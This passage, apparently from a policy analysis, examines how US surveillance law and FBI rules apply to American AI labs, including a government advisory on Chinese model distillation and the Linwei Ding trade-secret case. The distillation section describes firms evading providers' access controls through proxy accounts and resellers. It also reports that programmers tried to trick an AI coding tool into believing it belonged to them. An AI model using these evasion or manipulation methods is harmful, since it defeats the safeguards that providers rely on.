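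If the company creates a British subsidiary to run the London office, that subsidiary is not a United States person. Neither definition covers a company incorporated abroad, and the Defense Department's manual confirms that this applies even when an American corporation owns all of it. The subsidiary is a foreign organisation, so information about the hacking ability of a model it builds is foreign intelligence. American law would let the NSA intercept the subsidiary's internal messages in Britain without a judge's permission. The Americans who work there would keep their own protection as citizens. The agency also could not use the subsidiary as a pretext for targeting headquarters, because FISA would treat that as surveillance of the parent company.

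Buying an established British lab does not make it a United States person either. DeepMind was a British company when Google bought it in 2014, and a British company with an American parent has the same status as the London subsidiary. Oddly, if teams in London and California worked on the same model and code, the London team's discoveries would be foreign intelligence while the California team's would not. An agency that read about the California team in the London team's messages would still have to apply its rules on information about United States persons.

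An American start-up with foreign investors has the same protection as the Delaware company. Neither definition limits foreign ownership, so private investors from Tokyo or Shanghai could own every share. A state-owned investor is a harder case, because a company can lose its status as a United States person if a foreign government directs and controls it. A fund with a tenth of the shares and no say in management would fall far short of that, but neither definition specifies how much influence is too much.

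The hardest case is an informal research collective, such as EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. If a similar group had 400 members, 100 of them American, it could well be a United States person under FISA, which requires a "substantial number" of American members. It would probably not qualify under the President's order, which requires the group to be "substantially" made up of Americans. Under the Defense Department's manual, an organisation not known to be in the United States is presumed foreign until specific information shows otherwise, so the NSA might initially treat a collective that exists mainly on a chat server as foreign. Each American member would still have personal protection, and the group could settle its status by incorporating in an American state.

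### The Fourth Amendment and companies

The Constitution also protects companies, and a President cannot change it by executive order. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable searches, although a corporation cannot withhold its papers on the ground that they would incriminate it. But in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court said that companies do not have the same claim to privacy as individuals, and it allowed a regulator to demand reports from them.

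In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a safety inspector needed a warrant to search the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm. The Court kept an exception for closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or alcohol. If Congress regulated AI as heavily, the government might argue that its inspectors could enter labs without warrants.

Data centres are particularly exposed to aerial photography because a lab can't easily hide the cooling equipment and power lines that indicate how much computing it has. The Environmental Protection Agency once photographed a Dow chemical plant in Michigan from an aircraft, and in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this was not a search. The Court suggested that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to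 the public, such as satellite technology.

Foreign subsidiaries probably have no such rights while they operate abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad had no First Amendment rights, even if they were closely tied to American organisations, because separately incorporated organisations are separate legal entities. The case was about free speech, but the same reasoning would apply to a search of the London subsidiary's servers.

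### Who enforces the order

The President's order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and the NSA's manual contains a similar statement, so an American lab could not sue merely because an agency had broken the ban on studying its domestic activities. FISA does allow lawsuits, as Feldman notes, and the U.S. Code includes corporations among the "persons" it covers. A lab that the government had illegally wiretapped could therefore seek damages, but it would first have to learn of the wiretap. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to secret surveillance because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certainly about to.

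Officials do most of the enforcing. The amended order, in the copy published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, requires agency heads to report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advises the President, any activities that may be unlawful or contrary to a presidential directive. Agency heads must also give inspectors general, lawyers and privacy officials the information they need to do their jobs. These people can expose or help to stop an improper programme, but they are all part of the executive branch.

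The intelligence committees in Congress provide an outside check, and agencies must make new procedures available to them. Some members want more oversight, and H.R. 7901, a House bill introduced in the 2025–2026 Congress, includes a section on reporting violations of executive orders.

Even an accurate report might not settle whether an agency had broken Executive Order 12333. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read secret Justice Department opinions, told the Senate that the department did not think an executive order could bind a President. In its view, a President who departed from one had simply modified or waived it, and did not have to tell the public. If the department still holds that view, a lab's lawyers might not be able to tell from the order's text whether the government was following it.

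## What agencies learn about American labs while spying on foreigners

American agencies can learn about American labs without targeting them, because the foreigners they target talk about the labs, write to their staff and use their products. Chinese AI companies study their American rivals closely. In September 2026 the government published some of what it knew about this in an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of copying American models.

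### The distillation allegations

The firms allegedly used distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The developer's model gains some of the strong model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Labs often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the American labs' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China.

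In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling its models and that accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees had bypassed OpenAI's access controls. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned federal agencies in a memo that foreign entities, mostly Chinese, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models.

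The September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named more firms and gave more detail. It came from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The firms bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. MiniMax's programmers used Anthropic's coding tool for their own work and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

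The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. That is a strong claim, and the advisory is careless in places. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, and DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. News coverage such as *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) presented the copying as theft, though most of what the agencies describe is closer to breach of contract than to hacking.

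Much of the evidence could have come from the labs, whose logs show the prompts each account sent. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying looks more like a product of foreign intelligence, since logs would not show that. Even without targeting Anthropic, an agency that investigated how Moonshot built Kimi-K3 would learn something about Claude Fable 5, such as which abilities a rival thought worth copying and how well Anthropic's defences had worked.

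### An intercepted conversation

Suppose two engineers at a state-owned AI lab in Shanghai use American email accounts to discuss an American lab's unreleased model. A friend has told one of them how good the model is at breaking into computers, and they are planning how to find out more. Because an American company holds their email, the NSA would use Section 702 to collect it. If they used a Chinese messaging service, the NSA would intercept their messages under the President's order instead.

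Under Section 702, the surveillance court approves categories of intelligence and sets of rules for a year at a time, but not individual targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists the categories that the court had approved by the end of 2025: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and drugs. AI is not a separate category. Engineers at a state-owned lab would fit under foreign governments, but the NSA would need more justification to target engineers at a private start-up. For each email account it targets, the NSA must record in writing why it believes that the user is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to communicate intelligence in an approved category. Justice Department lawyers review these decisions afterwards.

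Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, points out in a fact sheet that Section 702 captures information about an American company only if one of about 350,000 foreign targets talks to or about it. Many of those targets probably mention the frontier labs, because the labs are so famous.

The statute also bans "reverse targeting". An agency may not target a foreigner abroad if its real purpose is to target a particular, known person in the United States, and FISA counts companies as persons. The NSA therefore could not target the Shanghai engineers to find out what the American lab was building. But if it wants intelligence on the Shanghai lab itself, it may read the engineers' email even if its analysts expect to learn about the American model too. A reviewer would have to judge the analysts' motives, perhaps by checking whether they ignored the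 engineers' emails about other subjects.

According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the NSA's minimisation rules generally require it to delete unreviewed messages after five years, although a senior official can approve keeping them longer. The NSA may identify an American company in a report only in certain cases, such as when readers need the name to understand the foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out that information about US persons has to be necessary, not just relevant. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April.

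The engineers' plan to learn more about the model is clearly foreign intelligence. The NSA could probably also report what they said about the model's hacking ability, since this explains why they want the model. The agency would have a hard time justifying a paragraph on the American lab's finances, which the engineers had mentioned in passing.

The report would normally call the lab "a named U.S. company". A reader who wanted the name, such as a White House official, would have to ask the NSA and show a need to know it. Only a designated NSA official can approve the request, and the name goes only to the person who asked. In 2025 the intelligence agencies received 14,174 unmasking requests of all kinds, approved 13,380 of them at least in part and rejected 239 outright, though one agency's figures are missing. The high approval rate may mean that officials ask only when they have good reason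 to, or that the standard is easy to meet.

The government could also warn the lab that someone was leaking. In the September advisory, a public warning of this kind, the government told the labs to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, share information with cloud companies, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The government might learn more from a private warning than it had from the intercept, because the lab's staff would want to discuss what the engineers had got right. The lab would have consented to share whatever its staff volunteered.

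### Searching for a lab by name

Analysts can also search messages the agencies have already collected, and ODNI confirms that the search term can be a company's name. An NSA analyst could look for every intercepted email that mentions the American lab. She would need specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence, and an NSA lawyer would have to approve the term before she used it to search the content of messages. A tip that Chinese hackers were trying to break into the lab would probably justify the search, but curiosity about the lab's next model would not.

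The FBI has less data to search because it receives only what is collected on targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025. Since 2024, its staff have needed a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for a US person.

ODNI's counts for the past three years are as follows. The FBI's years run from December to November.

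| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| US-person search terms: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA searches for US persons in metadata only, such as who emailed whom | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| NSA reports that mask a US person's identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
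| NSA reports that openly name a US person | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| Identities the NSA unmasked at another agency's request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

These counts include companies. In some cases the law requires figures only for individuals, but ODNI always uses FISA's broader definition of a US person. It does not say how many of the US persons are companies, so outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, the NSA searched for Anthropic last year.

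The number of search terms can overstate how many people were searched for, because one person can account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. Unmaskings jumped in both 2023 and 2025 because of a single report each year about foreign hackers trying to get into American infrastructure. Officials presumably wanted to know who the victims were, which is a fairly benign reason for unmasking them.

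The NSA has become less likely to mask the names of US persons, a change that has attracted less attention. In 2023 it openly named a US person in about 31% of the Section 702 reports that mentioned one, and in 2025 it did so in 49%. The agency may simply be writing more reports about hacking, where the reader needs to know which company to warn. Still, a lab can't count on its name being masked, and a reader could easily guess the name even if it were.

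### Orders to the AI companies themselves

An AI company can also receive a surveillance order about its customers. Section 702 lets the government direct an American "electronic communication service provider" to hand over a foreign target's messages. If one of the Shanghai engineers used an American chatbot, the government could try to get his questions and the chatbot's answers this way. The directive would not entitle the government to the company's research files or test results.

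A company that stores conversations for the public probably already met the old definition of a provider, which included businesses that store or process customers' data. Congress widened the definition in April 2024, after the surveillance courts ruled that a company, reportedly a data centre operator, did not meet it. The new definition adds any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could be used to. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) traces this change to section 25 of the renewal law. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

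The change therefore matters most for the businesses around the labs. A firm that rents out data-centre computers could receive a directive even if it never deals with the people whose messages pass through them. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told Congress in January that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

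A company can hand over only what it keeps. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that a messaging service with end-to-end encryption holds only scrambled text that it can't read. Chatbots are usually different, because the company's computers have to read a question to answer it. A lab that deleted conversations quickly would have less to hand over, but it would also have less evidence against anyone distilling its models.

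The distillers' use of resellers would complicate such a directive, because the NSA must have reason to believe that the person behind an account is a foreigner abroad. If the NSA met that requirement, the lab might even welcome the directive. Customers can sue a provider that improperly discloses their messages, but a company that obeys a Section 702 directive is legally protected. A company that objects can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, which can hold the company in contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply.

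### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported that day that Democrats had turned against renewing it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection continued because orders and directives in force when the law lapsed remain valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Lawmakers and their aides say the surveillance court approved another year of collection in March 2026. The order was not public as of late June, but Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

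In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Himes and Senator Mark Warner, his counterpart on the Senate intelligence committee, want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 25 civil society groups object to that plan and want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before they read Americans' messages. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought such a rule for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

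Two bills from earlier in the year differ on whether to change Section 702. H.R. 8035 would extend it as it was, while S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches about US persons and narrow the definition of a provider.

If Congress does nothing before the March order runs out, the government will generally need an individual FISA order to get the Shanghai engineers' email from an American company. The government would have to show probable cause that they are agents of a foreign power. That should be possible for employees of a state-owned lab but much harder for employees of a private one. The NSA could still intercept either group's messages overseas under the President's order. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft another executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

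The lapse also seems to have weakened a protection for Americans abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, it repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including the 2008 requirement that agencies get a court order to target a US person abroad. Existing orders stay in force, but for new targets the Attorney General's approval may be enough again, as it was before 2008. If so, an American researcher at a lab's London office has had less protection since June.

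### Data that agencies can buy

Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers, companies that collect and resell records from apps, advertisers and internet networks. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged that it buys records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States. The records show which computers exchanged data and when, but not the content of the messages.

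Records like these could reveal a fair amount about a lab. Traffic between its offices and a new data centre might show when the lab started using the site. Location data from phones might show that its engineers repeatedly visited a chip supplier, but neither kind of record would show how capable the lab's next model was.

An agency that buys data about an American lab does not need a FISA order, because it is not wiretapping anyone, but its other rules still apply. Although the Defense Department's manual treats information that the public can buy as publicly available, the NSA would still need an authorised purpose for collecting it, such as tracing a Chinese hacking group that had attacked the lab. Keeping an eye on a successful American company would not qualify. The groups opposing a quick renewal of Section 702 want Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole. Their case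 is strong where the government would need a court order to demand the same data directly.

### Whether Section 702 is a back door

Under Section 702, the government collects messages without individual court orders because the targets are foreign. Critics call this a back door because the government then searches those messages for Americans, whom it could not have targeted without an order. Official figures give the critics some support. In 2025 the government used individual FISA orders against an estimated 49 US persons, while agencies approved or used about 15,000 search terms about US persons in Section 702 data.

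The FBI's record also supports their case. The surveillance court found that the bureau's violations of the search rules had been "persistent and widespread", according to Just Security. Agents had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests.

The government replies that it has fixed the problem. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that the FBI's searches for US persons fell 94% between 2022 and 2025, and that auditors review every search and find that 98.9% follow the rules. In 2025 the FBI used at least 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned. The fact sheet also credits Section 702 with contributing to 89% of the FBI's technical reporting on emerging technology and 53% of its reporting on China, though a contribution could be anything from one detail to a whole report.

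The fall and the better record are impressive, but auditors can only review searches that the FBI recorded. Goitein argues that the bureau has failed to track all of its searches and that the true number may be much higher. A warrant requirement seems reasonable to me only if it makes exceptions for emergencies and for warning victims, since a lab under attack would not want the FBI to wait for a judge.

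A warrant rule would also miss much of what an agency might learn about a lab. It would apply when an analyst searched for the lab by name, but not when she read the Shanghai engineers' email to learn about the engineers themselves. AI tools could widen this gap. Just Security warns that a language model searches by meaning, so an analyst can find material about a particular American without typing an identifier that the system would log. She could ask what Chinese engineers had learned about unreleased American models, and the answer might cover every frontier lab.

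Collection under the President's order raises a bigger concern, because no court supervises it and it does not require a particular target. Just Security gives the example of SOMALGET, a programme under which the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. If the NSA collected all the data passing through a foreign data centre that an American lab was renting, it could collect the lab's traffic too. Only the Attorney General procedures would then limit what the NSA did with that traffic.

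Foreigners' conversations are a poor source for learning about a lab's research, though. The Shanghai engineers know only what a friend told them, and they may have misunderstood it or exaggerated it to impress a manager. An agency would also learn very little about a lab that kept its secrets, so most of what it learned would be about the labs that leak most.

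## The FBI and the theft of Google's AI secrets

When someone steals an American lab's secrets, the FBI investigates, usually with the lab's help. It can then see far more of the lab's work than the NSA could learn from foreigners' email. In the best-documented case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand of the company's confidential files while setting up his own AI company in China.

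### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

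The files described the computers Google uses to train its models, including its custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The government said there were 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

A few weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had also founded his own firm, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document that said they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

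On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

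Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads. Its investigators also saw footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this.

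Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home two days later, the day before his flight, and searched his cloud accounts a week after that. It had warrants for both searches. By then Google had worked out most of what had happened from its own logs, cameras and interviews.

### Theft or espionage?

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that differ mainly in whom the thief means to help. Theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison, requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner and to intend or know that the theft will hurt the owner. Economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents.

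Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, with four counts of theft. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced an expanded case with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. To connect Ding to the Chinese state, prosecutors cited his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and a company memo about selling services to state agencies and universities.

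Ding's lawyers objected that no foreign government had sponsored the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the Act does not require a sponsor, as Courthouse News reported. At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

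In August, less than seven months after the conviction, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts. The main problem was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

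On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The government doesn't need a jury verdict to impose sanctions, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

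The FBI would have had similar trouble if it had wanted to wiretap Ding under FISA. The surveillance court would have needed probable cause that he was working for a foreign power, and a private start-up in Shanghai isn't one. But the FBI had good evidence of theft, which was enough for ordinary search warrants.

### From assessment to full investigation

Two rulebooks govern inquiries like this one. The Justice Department issued *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* in 2008. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide*, which first appeared the same year, adds detailed rules on matters such as approvals, time limits and record-keeping. Under the guidelines, agents get more powerful tools as their evidence improves:

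| | What agents need | Time limit | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, such as preventing a crime, protecting a likely victim or collecting foreign intelligence, but no evidence against anyone | None in the guidelines | Read public sources and government records, interview people, recruit informants, watch people in public, accept information that companies offer, and subpoena the name behind a phone number or email account |
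| Preliminary investigation | An allegation or information pointing to a possible crime or national security threat, and a supervisor's approval | Six months, which a senior agent can extend to a year and headquarters can extend further | Use any lawful method except wiretaps, searches that need a warrant, and surveillance under the part of FISA that includes Section 702. Undercover operations and subpoenas for business records are allowed |
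| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat, or an official request for foreign intelligence, and a supervisor's approval | None | Use any lawful method, including wiretaps and home searches if a court approves |

A report from Google that an engineer had taken confidential files would have justified a preliminary investigation, but the FBI needed a full one to search Ding's home. The upload logs and faked badge scans were the kind of specific facts that the guidelines require for a full investigation.

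Under the guidelines, threats to national security include spying for foreign "organizations, or persons", as well as for governments. The FBI could therefore treat Ding's work for a private Chinese company as a national security matter from the start, even though prosecutors later had to prove a link to the Chinese government to convict him of espionage. An investigation can also cover a whole organisation, including its finances and its ties to foreign powers, if the facts suggest it is involved in racketeering, terrorism or another threat to national security. A front company set up to buy labs' secrets might qualify.

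Assessments are the most controversial level. The rules that followed COINTELPRO required specific facts suggesting a crime before the FBI could investigate someone, and Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, objects that the 2008 guidelines dropped this protection. The Justice Department answers that the FBI can't prevent attacks if it has to wait for tips, and that the methods allowed in an assessment are relatively mild. Some are, such as reading a lab's website, but recruiting one of its engineers as an informant is much more serious, and the guidelines allow both without any evidence of wrongdoing.

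### Why the FBI may work at home

According to the guidelines, the law and the President's order restrict other intelligence agencies inside the country more tightly than they restrict the FBI. The FBI has the police powers that Congress denied the CIA in 1947, but it has to work with prosecutors and judges, and a defendant can challenge its evidence in open court. In the Ding case, a judge examined the government's claim that Ding had stolen for China and found that the government had not proved it. If the NSA had made the same claim in a classified report, Ding would probably never have had a chance to answer it.

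This protection is incomplete, because many counterintelligence investigations never reach a court. The FBI may instead recruit a spy as a double agent, help remove her from the country or warn the company she was targeting.

The FBI can also collect foreign intelligence inside the United States when nobody has committed a crime. The President, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General or officials acting for them must first request intelligence on the subject. Agents can then open an assessment, which limits them to milder methods. To use stronger methods, they must open a full investigation with approval from the head of a field office or from headquarters. The FBI must then tell the Justice Department's National Security Division within 30 days. In this work, agents are supposed to deal with United States persons "openly and consensually to the extent practicable".

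If the White House wanted to know how quickly Chinese labs were catching up, for example, the FBI could ask Anthropic's researchers what they had noticed. Anthropic's own progress would not be foreign intelligence, so the FBI could not use this power to investigate it. The phrase "to the extent practicable" leaves the FBI some room to act secretly, but it would still need a court order for a wiretap.

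### Victim, witness or suspect

Google was the victim of Ding's theft, and it testified against him at trial, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which has said that it cooperated, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

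An AI lab has the most control over what the FBI sees when it is the victim of a theft. It can often decide whether to report the theft, and might stay quiet to avoid alarming investors or revealing its secrets at a trial. A lab that is a witness has less choice, because a grand jury can subpoena its records and order its employees to testify. If the lab is a suspect, agents can ask a judge for a warrant to search its offices, and prosecutors can charge the company or its executives. The Next Web reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server manufacturer, over exports to China. A lab executive who knowingly broke the export rules could also be charged.

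A lab can also go from victim to suspect during an investigation. If the FBI finds evidence of a different offence, the guidelines let it keep the evidence and pass it to the responsible agency. For example, agents invited in to trace a stolen model might find emails showing that the lab lied to its investors about security. The lab's lawyers would therefore have good reason to agree with the FBI in advance on which files the agents could see.

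The FBI also does not have to wait for a company to ask for help. It can open an investigation because a company "is or may be" a target of infiltration or recruitment, and it can look for the company's weak points in an assessment, both without the company's knowledge. To protect OpenAI from Chinese spies, agents could recruit an OpenAI employee as a source, just as they might if they suspected OpenAI itself. Their purpose would differ, but the employee might well tell them the same things. Agents would still need evidence to get a warrant, and the fact that a company is a likely victim is not evidence of a crime.

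### What the FBI learns, and whom it can tell

The FBI learned a good deal about Google from this case. It got more than 1,000 internal files from Ding's cloud account alone. It also learned how Google protects its secrets, because information counts as a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it confidential. The indictment, which is public, describes Google's logging of data transfers, its automatic limits on network access from China, and an alert that goes off when an employee's badge and login appear in different places.

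Still, the files were about chips and data centres, so the FBI would have learned little from them about what Google's unreleased models could do. But if someone stole a model's weights, agents who recovered them from the thief's computer would have a copy of the model itself, and they might have to run it to confirm what it was.

The guidelines encourage the FBI to share what it learns. Agents are supposed to keep information and pass it to other law enforcement agencies, intelligence agencies and the White House where it is useful, even if it does not help the original investigation. Several other rules restrict this, but most of them do more to keep a lab's secrets from the public and its competitors than from other parts of the government:

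- The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An agency that shares them for an authorised purpose can argue that it has that authority.
- Grand jury proceedings are secret, but prosecutors may share foreign intelligence and counterintelligence from them with intelligence officials.
- The Economic Espionage Act requires judges to protect the confidentiality of trade secrets during a prosecution.
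- The Privacy Act limits the records that agencies keep about citizens and permanent residents, but it does not protect companies.

Under the President's order, an agency that receives the information also needs its own reason to keep it. The NSA could keep Google's stolen chip designs to work out what China might have gained, but not just to follow Google's progress. A company would find it hard to enforce these limits because the guidelines create no rights it could rely on in court. Senior FBI officials can also approve departures from the guidelines, although they must notify the Justice Department.

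### Has counterintelligence fallen behind?

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that several former officials told the House intelligence committee on 21 July 2026 that the government was not doing enough to protect AI companies from spies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the frontier labs and that the government had to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer held all the important secrets. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets now included more private companies.

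The Ding case partly supports them. He copied files for almost a year, and another seven months passed before Google noticed anything. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the FBI knew about him before Google did. But Ding was working largely for himself, and Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. More agents hunting for Chinese spies might not have found an engineer whom no spy service had recruited, and Google's security team was better placed to catch him.

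Recent presidential orders on quantum computing direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect American research. The White House has also told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI. But, as Defense One points out, it has not set up a comparable counterintelligence framework for AI. If it did, the FBI would presumably spend more time with the labs' security teams and learn more about their research, even if no one intended that.

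Other cases from 2026 mostly concern chips, which are harder to smuggle than files and easier to trace. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, The Next Web reports. In June an American court sentenced an Israeli citizen working in Arizona to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In December, Lotz mentioned a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. The FBI could look into something like that without evidence of a theft, because a possible attempt at infiltration or recruitment is enough.

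### Concerns about ethnic profiling

Civil rights groups and many scientists argue that the hunt for Chinese spies has unfairly singled out people of Chinese origin. Much of their evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018. Several of its cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. Both cases were about whether the professors had disclosed their links to China, and neither man was charged with stealing secrets.

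The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that prejudice influenced prosecutors but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Defenders of such investigations say that the Chinese government recruits people with family or professional ties to China, so agents who ignored those ties would miss real spies. The FBI's guidelines forbid conduct that breaks the Justice Department's rules on the use of race. But an agent can open an assessment without evidence against anyone, which makes it hard to tell whether she chose an engineer because of what he did or where he was born.

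The objection came up in the Ding case too. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reports that in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. That is 50% longer than Ding's sentence, so Ding would probably have been punished even if he had taken the files to an American rival. The comparison does less to justify the espionage charges. Prosecutors added them a year after the theft charges and could not support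 them with evidence that Ding was stealing for the Chinese government.

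## The NSA's access to unreleased American models since June 2026

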